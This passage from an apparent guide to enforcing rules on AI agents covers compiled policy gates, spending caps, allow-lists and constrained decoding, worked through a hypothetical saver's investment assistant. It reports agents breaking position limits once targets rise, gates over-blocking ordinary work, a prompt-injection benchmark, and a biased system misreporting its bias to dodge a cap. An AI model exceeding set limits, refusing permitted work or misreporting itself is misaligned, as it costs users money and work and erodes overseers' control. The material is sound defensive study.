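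- MATERIALIZE writes the surviving rules to a file, each with its original sentence, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

For the airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model picks the condition "cabin is basic economy" and attaches it to the tool that changes flights. RESOLVE confirms that the tool exists and accepts a reservation number, which is needed to look up the cabin.

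This process is only partly automatic, because people wrote the vocabulary of 34 conditions and the code that evaluates each one. The model only matches sentences to conditions and tools, so it doesn't have to determine how code checks whether a cabin is basic economy.

It still made many mistakes. The table shows the faults RESOLVE found in candidate rules for an airline and a retailer from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service conversations.

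| Fault in the candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Reads a field that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that nothing in the system can ever satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers "all tools" and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total faulty | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

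The four retail candidates in the first row came from a harmless sentence in the policy, which tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer has logged in, including the two tools needed to log in. A human agent would never read the sentence that way, but a gate would have enforced the rule exactly, and no customer could have done anything. RESOLVE repaired the rule by exempting the two login tools.

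The saver could easily write the same fault. "Send nothing until I have approved a first alert" blocks the first alert.

Yu and colleagues drew a separate set of candidates and switched off all the checks. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. A stronger model doesn't remove the problem. One leading commercial model produced 91 airline candidates, six of which read a field the tool didn't have. It also produced a rule that required a login in the airline system, which has no login, so the rule would have blocked every call.

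These checks find rules that can't work, but they miss rules that work and mean the wrong thing. For example, a telephone company's instruction said to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. That rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations, in which it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

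Even the compiled basic economy rule wrongly refuses to let passengers change cabin without changing flights, which another sentence in the policy allows. An audit of the gate's refusals found four such errors. The compiler can also miss a clause, and then the gate permits whatever the clause forbids without anyone noticing. The compiler found candidate rules in only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve.

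### What the compiled rules changed

Yu and colleagues then tested the compiled rules as a gate on an agent. They used gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model small enough for a company to run on its own machines, to extract the rules, act as the agent and simulate the customer. The agent had the policy in its prompt throughout. They counted breaches with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, so that the gate wasn't evaluated against its own rules.

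| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that broke the policy, strict reading | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Changes that broke the policy, lenient reading | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The strict and lenient readings differ over one clause, which requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a change. The strict reading requires a separate "yes" for each change, while the lenient reading lets one "yes" cover every change the agent has just announced. Nearly half of the airline's original breaches disappear on the lenient reading. The fall in breaches is large on either reading, but the size of the headline fall, from 66.3% to 2.6%, depends partly on how Yu and colleagues chose to read a loosely written clause.

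With the gate on, the airline agent also made only a third as many changes. It still completed no fewer tasks, which matters because an agent that did nothing would commit no breaches. Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, though the airline improvement is significant when the agent has to succeed on two, three or four attempts at the same task. More than half of the remaining retail breaches, 21 of 40, fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

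The cost in legitimate work showed up on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The compiled rules stopped nearly all of the attacks. In runs without any attack, they also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

| Type of work | No gate | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel booking | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
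| Office work (email, files, calendar) | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The first two losses could be due to chance, but the others are too large. Most of the damage comes from one kind of rule, which lets the agent act only on people, links and files that the user named. In Slack, this blocks normal requests such as summarizing an article that a colleague posted, because the user hasn't named the link. The rule is even less suitable for a recommender, whose job is to find things the user hasn't named. "Only securities I have mentioned" would be easy to test but would leave the saver's assistant with nothing to do. A list of approved funds avoids this, because the assistant can still pick a fund that the saver wasn't thinking about.

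These results come from the company that owns the system. It has published the rules it enforced, its compilation reports and the hand-written checker, but not the compiler or the gate, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't regenerate them.

### Generated code or a model as judge

NOMOS limits the model to a fixed vocabulary, but ToolGuard, the system described in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), lets the model write the checks as ordinary Python code. A model first lists the policy sentences that apply to each tool and invents requests that comply with or violate each sentence. ToolGuard turns those requests into tests, and a model writes the checking code and rewrites it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. This resembles the saver's sorting of past alerts, except that the cases are invented. A person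 can correct both the list and the code.

A model that misreads a sentence can write a wrong test and then wrong code that passes it. The IBM researchers therefore wrote 61 tests to check the generated code after it had been through its own tests. Code from GPT-4.1 passed 82% of them on average when it started from a list made by people, and 75% when it started from a machine-made list. For the worst tool it passed only 54%. Code from the older GPT-4o passed 31%.

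ToolGuard still raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The share of tasks the agent got right in all ten runs rose from 22.7% to 50%. Zwerdling and colleagues published these results in the industry track of EMNLP, a peer-reviewed conference on language processing. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* now offers ToolGuard as a component for people who build agents. But all 22 tasks involve a forbidden request, so refusing too much would have lowered these scores only a little.

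Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, ran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, 26 of which require the agent to change something. They compared it with their own system, in which a second model judges each change before the agent makes it. This model reads the whole conversation, the policy and a machine-written checklist, then allows the change or blocks it with a message about what is missing. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts.

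| Agent | No check | Generated code | Model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The generated code made two of the three agents worse because it blocked legitimate changes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of tasks requiring a change that the agent completed every time fell from 13 to 5. The model judge didn't reduce that number for any agent. But its advantage was much smaller in retail and telecom, where Kang and colleagues tested only GPT 5.4 and the judge added about one percentage point.

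Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the information available to each check. They went through the airline policy by hand and found 43 separate requirements. Only 14 depend on the tool call alone, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on something the agent should have looked up first. For example, a booking made after the customer said "yes" produces the same tool call as one made without asking. If customers had said "yes" to half of these bookings, a check based only on the tool call could do no better than chance.

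The argument is correct, but it concerns what information a check receives, not whether code or a model does the checking. The saver's limit of two alerts a week has the same problem, since the third order of the week looks the same as the first, and a log solves it. For confirmation, NOMOS records the customer's "yes" as a fact that expires after one change. It's unclear how far Kang and colleagues' comparison applies to ToolGuard as its designers describe it. Kang and colleagues say the generated checks receive no chat history, while Zwerdling and colleagues say they receive it and can call lookup tools. The published code may differ from the design in the paper, in which case the table represents the code fairly but not the design.

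Yu and colleagues compared their gate with their own version of a PolicyGuard-style judge and found no significant difference in completed airline tasks. The judge added 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer. When they replaced the judge with a model they could run locally, it did significantly worse than the gate.

Their audit also gives a rough idea of how a model judge goes wrong. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess 160 changes and compared its verdicts with those of the hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77. In 30 of these, the model got a plain fact wrong, such as deciding that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. In 43, the disagreement was about what the clause meant, usually whether one "yes" covers several changes. The hand-written rules were wrong in three, and one case stayed unresolved. Claude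 Sonnet 4.5 is about a year old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes about deadlines, but they would still have to guess what the confirmation clause was meant to require.

Using a model as judge doesn't avoid translation errors either if the judge works from a translation. Kang and colleagues compared their machine-written checklist with the airline policy and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, eight partly and one not at all. It also repeatedly gave a free baggage allowance as three bags when the policy allows four. For this reason, they give the judge the full policy. When a model drafts the clauses, checking each number against the original by eye is a sensible minimum and takes a few minutes.

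A model can also make the judgment while code controls the action. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a separate system despite the similar name, a tool that changes records stays locked until a model decides the customer has met the policy's conditions for it. The agent can't bypass the lock, but the model can still open it by mistake.

Code can test the saver's four clauses without a model, because every fact they use is in an order, a log, the brokerage's records or a list. For the clause about recent news, a second model could read the news about a fund and record "no concern found" with a date, and the gate could refuse any alert without a recent entry. The code would then guarantee that the check took place, but the saver would still rely on the model to read the news correctly.

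## Setting caps: what to count and how high

The saver's old alerts are consistent with any limit from $4,000 to just under $6,000 per purchase, and they don't show how much the saver should spend in total. Setting a cap means deciding what to count and then how high to set the limit, and even a very low cap has no effect on anything it doesn't count.

Suppose the only limits were $4,000 per purchase and two alerts a week. A saver who acted on every alert would spend $8,000 a week, or $80,000 in ten weeks, without the assistant breaking a rule. The $20,000 cap on total spending would stop the purchases after the fifth, in the third week.

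| What the cap counts | The saver's limit | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of one purchase | $4,000 | Any number of purchases |
| Total spent | $20,000 | Spending it all in one day or on one fund |
| Spending per period | $8,000 a week, which follows from the other limits | Spending that continues for years |
| Number of alerts | Two in any seven days | The size of each purchase and the choice of alerts |
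| Money committed before results are known | $20,000 until the saver reviews the results | Bad choices that the results don't reveal |

The saver can work out the total from the largest loss they could accept. If they could accept losing $10,000 and think the funds on the list might lose half their value, the total should be at most $20,000.

The gate should count all the money the saver has spent in response to alerts, rather than the current value of the purchases. If it counted current value and a $4,000 holding fell to $2,000, the total would fall by $2,000, and the assistant could suggest putting another $2,000 into the same fund.

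Unanswered alerts can also let the saver exceed the $20,000 cap. Suppose the saver has spent $16,000 on four purchases. Two more $4,000 alerts could both pass the check, because each alone would bring the total to exactly $20,000, but a saver who acted on both would spend $24,000 in total. The gate can prevent this by counting an alert as money spent until the saver declines it or it expires.

The limit on alerts mainly protects the saver's time. It should cover any seven days in a row, since a limit per calendar week would allow two alerts on Sunday and two more on Monday. It should also define an alert, or the assistant could put ten funds into one message. If the assistant sends the first two acceptable ideas it finds, it can't send a better one it finds later that week. It could instead collect ideas all week and send the best two on Friday, though this would delay some by a few days.

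The saver's limits would still allow all $20,000 to go into one fund, which the saver may accept because it is only a tenth of their savings. The drug company Bayer uses spending caps to prevent a similar concentration, according to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*. The caps keep advertising bots from relying too heavily on established data suppliers, which would leave less room to test new ones.

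### Splitting a purchase to stay under a cap

A limit on single purchases leaves room for splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. The saver's gate would block an alert for $8,000 of one fund but pass two alerts for $4,000 each. This can happen without any attempt to evade the limit, because the assistant may rank the same fund first twice in a week.

The gate can add up purchases of the same fund over a period and apply the $4,000 limit to the sum. With a seven-day period, the gate blocks the second alert but would let the same alert through eight days later. A longer period catches purchases split over a longer time, but it also blocks more purchases the saver would have wanted. The sum also misses close substitutes. Two funds that track the same stock index have different identifiers, so $4,000 of each would count as two unrelated purchases.

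The $20,000 total doesn't have these problems, because the pieces of a split purchase still add up to the same amount. But every purchase has to count toward the same total. If the saver ran two assistants and each had its own $20,000 counter, the real limit would be $40,000. The saver's account should therefore have a single counter.

### Money committed before results arrive

A total can also be too loose when it takes time to learn whether the spending works. The media executive Popov, in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, gives an example from advertising. A brand's agent has $200,000 to spend and starts shifting money, at a rate of $1,000 an hour, to a new mix of television and retail advertising. Sales figures good enough to judge the change take 48 hours to arrive. By then the agent has committed

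$1,000 per hour × 48 hours = $48,000

to an untested idea, while staying well within its budget. Even then, the first figures are only an estimate with a margin of error.

Popov proposes a second, smaller limit on what the agent may commit before the evidence meets a standard agreed in advance. In his example the limit is $12,000, so an agent spending $1,000 an hour would reach it after 12 hours and then wait 36 hours for the figures. At $250 an hour, it could keep spending for the full 48. If the evidence is late, the agent pauses. Its own confidence in the new mix doesn't count as evidence, and it can't restart the count by moving money to another channel or passing the work to a second agent.

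A lower limit also makes the test less informative. If evidence grows in proportion to spending, a $12,000 test yields a quarter of the evidence that a $48,000 test would, and its margin of error is twice as wide. Before it sets the limit, the brand should work out how much a useful test would cost. If that is more than it can afford to lose, it shouldn't run the test.

The saver has to wait much longer than 48 hours, because a few weeks of fund prices are mostly noise. If they waited a year at $8,000 a week, they would commit $416,000, more than twice their savings. A weekly limit low enough to prevent this would allow about one purchase every ten weeks. The $20,000 total is simpler, as long as the saver renews it only after reviewing the results.

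### The best height for one cap

A high cap allows purchases that are too large, while a low one reduces purchases that should have been large. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies this tradeoff in a simple model. The right action *x* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An AI system observes *x* but has a fixed upward bias *b*, so it chooses *x* + *b*. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

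Now add a cap *k* that is higher than *b*. If *x* is below *k* − *b*, the system can still choose *x* + *b*, and the loss is *b*². If *x* is above *k* − *b*, the cap binds (it changes what the system does). The system then chooses *k*, and the loss is (*k* − *x*)². The average over all values of *x* is

L(k) = b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³]/3

As *k* rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − k)². The rate is zero at k = 1 − b, which is the best cap if *b* is less than one half.

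The same result follows without calculus. A small change in the cap matters only when the cap binds, so the best cap is the average right action in those cases. With b = 0.25 and a cap of 0.75, the cap binds whenever *x* is between 0.5 and 1, and those values average 0.75.

| Cap, with b = 0.25 | How often it binds | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Never | 0.0625 |
| 1.00 | 25% | 0.0521 |
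| 0.75 | 50% | 0.0417 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 | Always | 0.1458 |

The best cap removes a third of the loss. A cap of 0.5 cancels the whole gain, and a cap of 0.25 more than doubles the loss. A cap of 1 rules out only actions that could never be right, yet it achieves half of the possible improvement, so it is a good starting point for someone who knows the largest sensible amount but doesn't know how biased the system is.

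Setting the cap too low is worse than setting it too high by the same amount. A cap 0.25 below the best one adds 0.0208 to the loss, twice the 0.0104 added by a cap 0.25 above it. Caps also help less when the bias is small. With a bias of b, the best cap removes a share 4b/3 of the loss, which is only 13% when b is 0.1.

In the saver's case, suppose the right size for a purchase is anywhere from $0 to $5,000 and the assistant always suggests $1,000 too much. The bias is then a fifth of the range, so the best cap is four fifths of it, or $4,000. The assistant would reach this cap on 40% of purchases, so reaching a cap often doesn't show that it is too tight.

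### When the bias is unknown

The saver probably doesn't know how far the assistant overshoots. The obvious approach is to estimate the average bias and subtract it from 1, but the resulting cap is too high. As Bergemann and colleagues show, the best common cap is

1 − √E[b²]

where E[b²] is the average of the squared bias. The formula holds as long as the resulting cap is at least as high as every possible value of *b*.

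Suppose the bias *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average of *b*² is 0.08, whose square root is 0.28, so the best cap is about 0.72. This is tighter than the 0.80 cap suggested by the average bias of 0.2, because large biases do disproportionate damage under squared loss.

In this example, using the wrong formula raises the expected loss only slightly. The loss is 0.080 with no cap, 0.0453 with a cap of 0.80 and 0.0436 with the best cap. Learning which bias the system has would help more, because the saver could then leave an unbiased system uncapped and cap a biased one at 0.60, for an average loss of 0.0373. Asking the system wouldn't be enough, since a biased system could claim to be unbiased to avoid the cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no choice of permitted ranges based on the system's own report does better than the single cap.

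### Where the model's assumptions fail

Real purchases aren't spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and real systems overshoot by varying amounts. Under squared loss, the best cap is still the average right amount in the cases where the system suggests more than the cap. To estimate this, the saver can look at the nine alerts that suggested $6,000 or more and write down what they would have been happy to spend on each. Any cap between $4,000 and $6,000 would limit the same nine, so if their answers average $4,100, the cap should be about $4,100. Nine alerts is a small sample, so the saver can reasonably round down.

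Squared loss also counts spending $1,000 too much and spending $1,000 too little as equally bad. But a saver who has spent too little can usually buy more later, while one who has spent too much may already have lost the money. If an excess is *w* times as bad as a shortfall of the same size, the same calculation gives a best cap of 1 − b√w, provided that this is at least *b*. With b = 0.25 and excesses four times as bad, the best cap falls from 0.75 to 0.50. This reverses the earlier advice that it is safer to set a cap too high.

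The most important difference for the saver is that the system in the model knows the cap and chooses the highest permitted action, whereas the saver's gate discards an alert for $4,500, so the saver buys nothing. If a blocked action counts as 0 and the system doesn't adjust, a cap of 0.75 produces an expected loss of 0.32, about five times the loss with no cap. That overstates the harm to a saver, whose unspent money is still in the bank. But the risk of blocked purchases is a good reason to put the $4,000 limit in the assistant's prompt as well as in the gate, so that the assistant suggests $4,000 instead of a higher amount.

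The model also covers only one decision at a time, so it can't show how large the total should be and doesn't include splitting.

### Caps that brokers and card issuers enforce

Financial regulators have required caps on automated orders for years, but they mostly let firms choose the numbers. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange to reject orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. Where appropriate, they must also set finer thresholds for a sector or a single security. To prevent mistakes, they must reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. Checking over a short period can catch an oversized order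 that someone has split into pieces.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer can't raise their own. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. But these limits exist to contain the broker's exposure, so a broker could comply fully and still let the saver's assistant spend the entire $200,000 of the saver's own money.

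A threshold only has to be "appropriate", so firms need a reason for the number they pick. The 2024 edition of FINRA's *Market Access Rule* asks firms whether they keep documents showing that their controls and settings are reasonable. The 2026 edition still reports firms without reasonable order limits or preset thresholds, more than 15 years after the SEC adopted the rule. The saver could meet the same standard by writing a one-sentence reason for each cap, such as "$20,000, because I can afford to lose half of it".

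The EU's counterpart, known as RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires investment firms to apply several limits before an order reaches the market:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range, both one by one and over a period.
- A maximum order value limits the money in one order.
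- A maximum order volume limits its size in units, such as shares.
- A message limit restricts how many messages a firm can send to the market.

Value and volume need separate limits because an order for a million shares at one cent each is worth only $10,000. The saver's rules have no price collar, so a $4,000 order for a fund at 10% above its last price would pass because the amount is within the cap.

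Limits on payment cards for AI agents follow a similar pattern. *Virtual cards for AI agents*, a marketing guide from the card issuer Ramp, describes a limit per transaction, a cumulative limit and a "velocity" limit on the number of transactions in a given time. The issuer automatically declines a purchase that fails any check. Ramp also recommends setting cards to expire, for example after an hour for a single order of office supplies and after a year for a monthly subscription. Expiry stops a forgotten subscription even if each payment is small. Ramp notes that some of the controls depend on the issuer.

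### Limits and alerts

Many budget settings only send a warning instead of stopping the spending, which matters most when nobody is watching. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overran their budgets. It describes how an agent that keeps retrying a failed step, at a few cents per attempt, can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

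Suppose each attempt costs three cents and the agent makes five a second, so it spends $540 an hour. A warning set at $50 goes out after about six minutes, but if the owner is asleep for eight hours, the bill reaches $4,320. A $50 cap would have held the bill to $50 plus any charges still being processed.

Khan's collection shows that the same failure has occurred in many independent projects, but not how common overruns are, because he went looking for them. He also found 14 requests for budget controls that the software lacked. Before relying on a provider's "budget", a customer should check whether reaching it blocks further spending or just triggers an email.

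Alerts are still useful alongside limits. The European Commission requires firms to check orders before submitting them and to monitor trading with real-time alerts, including alerts when limits are breached. A message at $16,000 would give the saver time to review four purchases before the last one uses up the total.

### Whether agents keep to limits without a gate

The gate is needed because agents don't reliably obey a budget in their instructions. Recent experiments suggest that newer agents are good at staying within budget in ordinary conditions, but their compliance can drop sharply when the limit conflicts with a goal.

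*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated economic jobs. In one job, the agent manages a fund with a limit on how much it may put into a single risky asset, for example 20%. Some agents received only a return target, while others also faced pressure from another character, such as a manager or client. A separate test ran for 30 rounds and raised the target every ten. The table gives the share of the agents' actions that broke the limit.

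| Model | Target only | Pressure from another character | Rounds 11–20, after the target rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 42% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 38% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 12% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 17% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 81% | 100% |

When a user directly asked the agents to break the limit, none did. They seem to have recognized an improper request, but not that pursuing a proper one could also lead them to break the limit. The last column is the most worrying, because it includes GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which had almost perfect records in the shorter tests. All eight models complied for the first ten rounds. After that, no permitted trade could reach the higher target, and on average 87.5% of actions broke the limit. In matched runs where the target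 stayed the same, no model broke the limit, so the higher target must have caused the change.

Ling and colleagues print a prompt that states the minimum wage for a hiring task, but they don't make clear whether the fund managers' prompts stated the position limit, so some agents may not have known it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how targets affect agents than of whether agents ignore written caps. Either way, the saver shouldn't give the assistant a goal that the caps make unreachable. "Double my savings this year" is unreachable with a $20,000 total cap, because even doubling that money would add only a tenth to the savings.

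Small purchases without such a target went better. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers. The agents passed 304 of 324 runs on tasks about working within a budget, and seven models passed every one. These models include GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which are much newer than the ones Ling and colleagues tested. The company behind the benchmark also runs the service the agents used to reach the models, and the budgets were often only a few cents.

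However, agents can waste money within a budget. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a seller twice for the same company filing and spent 1.3 cents in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the repeat charge, bought the filing elsewhere and spent 2.2 cents. Both runs stayed within budget, and the one with the mistake cost less, so a spending cap would not have caught it. Agents also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's list price. Regulators require brokers to use duplicate checks and price limits, which address these two problems, and Chen and colleagues recommend similar checks on receipts and prices.

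Budgets are harder to keep when the agent has to calculate the final price. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) tested 11 models, with and without extended reasoning, on assembling sets of products, such as the parts of a computer, while accounting for coupons and delivery fees. The best pairing of model and reasoning setting met the budget in 87.3% of tasks. GPT-5.5 met it in 86.3% with extended reasoning and 61.9% without. Some budgets also set a minimum, so a failure could mean that the agent had spent too little.

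### Whether a cap becomes a target

A stated cap could backfire if agents tried to use all of it. In individual examples from Chen and colleagues, only some agents spent their whole budget. On a question about interest-rate odds, with a budget of six cents for data, GPT-6 Astra spent 1.2 cents and DeepSeek V4 Pro spent 2.25 cents. On a question about crypto investments, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each spent their whole budget of three cents on web searches. Sol's answer earned full marks, so it may have needed all of those searches.

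In negotiations, the size of the budget has a clearer effect. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI buyers bargain with AI sellers under various budgets. When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyers tended to accept the first offer below the budget instead of pressing for a better one, though they weren't trying to spend the whole amount. When the price is negotiable, it may therefore be better to give the agent a lower target price and keep the real cap in the gate.

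A budget can also let an agent keep spending on a hopeless task. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) had five leading models estimate how much more they would need to spend to finish a task. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at judging their budgets (a correlation of about 0.35). For long tasks, a smaller limit with a review partway through will therefore waste less money than a single total.

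The saver's funds trade at market prices, so the assistant has nothing to negotiate and can safely be given the $4,000 limit. Having the figure might still lead it to suggest larger purchases. If a third of the old alerts were for less than $2,000 and almost none of the new ones are, the assistant is probably treating the cap as a target. This is a better sign than many suggestions of exactly $4,000, which wouldn't prove the problem because the cap also cuts larger suggestions down to that amount.

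## Building the eligible set: filters, allow-lists and pre-screened options

The saver's caps limit what a bad pick can cost, but they would let the assistant spend the $20,000 on any of the 5,000 securities. Code can exclude most of these by testing recorded attributes, such as a fund's age or fee. A person has to judge whatever can't be decided from the records.

### From 5,000 securities to 60 funds

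The counts in this table are invented, like the rest of the saver's case.

| Test | Who applies it | Securities left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 5,000 |
| Is a fund, not one company's share or bond | Code | 900 |
| Has at least ten years of published prices | Code | 520 |
| Charges at most 0.5% a year | Code | 260 |
| Holds at least $500 million | Code | 170 |
| Is the cheapest remaining fund for its index | Code | 84 |
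| The saver has read about it and approves | Saver | 60 |

The tests for type, age, fee and size each apply to one security at a time, so the saver can run them in any order and end up with the same 170. The order only changes how strict each test appears. To see which funds the ten-year test alone excludes, the saver can drop it, keep the other three and look at the funds this adds. If it adds 40 and the saver would happily own 30 of them, the test is probably too strict.

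The test for the cheapest fund compares funds with each other, so it has to run after those four. If it ran first, it could keep a cheap fund that is too small and discard a larger one tracking the same index. The size test would then remove the small fund and leave nothing for that index. Keeping one fund per index also stops the assistant from getting around the caps by splitting a large purchase between two funds that track the same index.

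The saver could stop at the 84 funds that pass the five coded tests and use those tests as the rule. That would save work, but a fund would become eligible when it turned ten years old without anyone reviewing it. The tests also depend on accurate data and, unlike the approved list, don't show that the saver understands a fund. Running them first still makes the saver's reading manageable. At ten minutes each, 84 funds take 14 hours, while 5,000 securities would take 833 hours.

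### Allowing or forbidding

The saver could instead write a blocklist that forbids the other 4,940 securities. On the first day, both lists would permit the same 60 of the 5,000. But if a company went public the next week, the blocklist would let the assistant propose its shares, and the allow-list wouldn't. A blocklist also lets through any other security outside the 5,000, and any name that the language model misspells or makes up.

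A list of forbidden items works well when nearly everything is acceptable and the exceptions are few and known, as when a family wants to keep a dozen titles out of its film recommender. An allow-list is the better default for the saver, because a wrongly included fund can lose the saver money, while wrongly excluding one means a missed purchase. The saver can still keep a short list of forbidden funds as well, so that if worrying news comes out about an approved fund, they can suspend it the same day and decide later whether to remove it from the allow-list.

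### Filtering before or after the ranking

If the assistant ranks all 5,000 securities before the gate removes the forbidden ones, a shortlist of ten will usually contain no permitted fund. When the scores are unrelated to which funds the saver permits, the highest-ranked permitted fund will be in about 82nd place on average. A permitted fund is even less likely to make the shortlist if scoring errors push obscure securities to the top, as they did in the earlier model. If code applies the list first, the assistant ranks only the 60 permitted funds and never runs out of candidates.

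Filtering first hides what the saver is missing. The assistant could rank all 5,000 securities once a month, without sending alerts, to show the saver which forbidden ones repeatedly rank highest. The gate should still check the finished order against the list.

### Who approves a fund and when the approval ends

For each fund, the list should record who approved it and when, what evidence they used, and when the approval expires. The evidence should come from the fund's own documents, not from the assistant's reasons for recommending it. The assistant can suggest candidates, but if it also approved them, the same errors that inflate a fund's score could get the fund onto the list. A ready-made list from a broker has a similar weakness if the broker earns more from some funds than from others.

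A fund can change after the saver approves it. The saver could let each approval last a year and have code suspend a fund sooner if its fee rises above 0.5%, it merges with another fund or it starts tracking a different index. A fund whose approval has ended should drop off the list automatically. A saver who forgets to renew it then loses some choice, which is safer than keeping a fund that nobody has rechecked. Renewing 60 approvals takes about ten hours a year at ten minutes each. The saver should spread the renewals over the year, five a month, or all 60 approvals could end on the same day and leave the assistant with nothing to propose.

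### Making the model choose from the list

For a list of 60 funds, the program can give each a short identifier and ask the model to return one. If the returned identifier isn't on the list, the program asks again. The alert should take the fund's name from the list, not the model's text, because the model could return the identifier of one fund while describing another. One identifier should mean "no alert this week", so that the model doesn't have to pick a fund when none looks good.

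A lookup catches a wrong identifier only after the model has produced it. That hardly matters to the saver, but it can matter in some large recommenders, where a language model writes the identifiers of items one after another. Each identifier, called a Semantic ID, is a short sequence of codes, and similar items begin with the same codes. Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vectorizing the Trie* that such a model can use all its computing time on items that are out of stock or out of date, so a filter at the end may leave nothing to show.

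*Constrained decoding* prevents this by restricting the model while it writes. The program arranges the permitted identifiers in a tree. Before the model writes each code, the program looks up which codes can still lead to a permitted identifier and rules out the rest. In a small example from Su and colleagues, an identifier has three codes, each 1, 2 or 3. Only three of the 27 combinations are permitted: 1-2-1, 3-1-2 and 3-1-3. The model must begin with 1 or 3. If it writes 3, the next code has to be 1, and the last can be 2 or 3.

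Su and colleagues use this method on YouTube, in one case to restrict recommendations to 20 million fresh videos. The restriction takes 0.25% of the model's running time. An earlier version, which kept the tree on an ordinary processor instead of the specialized chip that runs the model, doubled the running time.

The restriction slows the model more if the permitted set keeps changing. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search engine that Uber Eats is building, in which a model writes a whole page of restaurants and dishes. Every restaurant must exist and deliver to the customer's address, no chain may appear twice, and each dish must be on the menu of the restaurant it is listed under. The permitted set therefore differs between customers and shrinks with every restaurant the model writes. The model took about five times as long with the researchers' first version of the restrictions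 as it did without any, and about 1.7 times as long with their fastest version.

In a test without the tree and the eligibility data, the pages still looked right. All twenty restaurant places were full and only 0.3% of the pages listed a restaurant twice, but none of the restaurants existed. Only about one in ten billion well-formed identifiers belongs to a real restaurant or dish, so a model that gets only the format right will almost never name one. With both restrictions on, every page passed a separate check against the catalog.

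These figures come from the companies that built the systems, and they aren't directly comparable because the two systems differ in more than their rules. *ZeroGR* (2026) notes that skipping forbidden options can slow a model down rather than save computing time, because chips handle one large, regular calculation more efficiently than many small, irregular ones.

### What a forced choice does to the model's scores

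Restricting a model to permitted options can make it look more certain than it is. *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026) gives the usual formula. If the model gives code *c* a raw score z_c, the probability of writing it is

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

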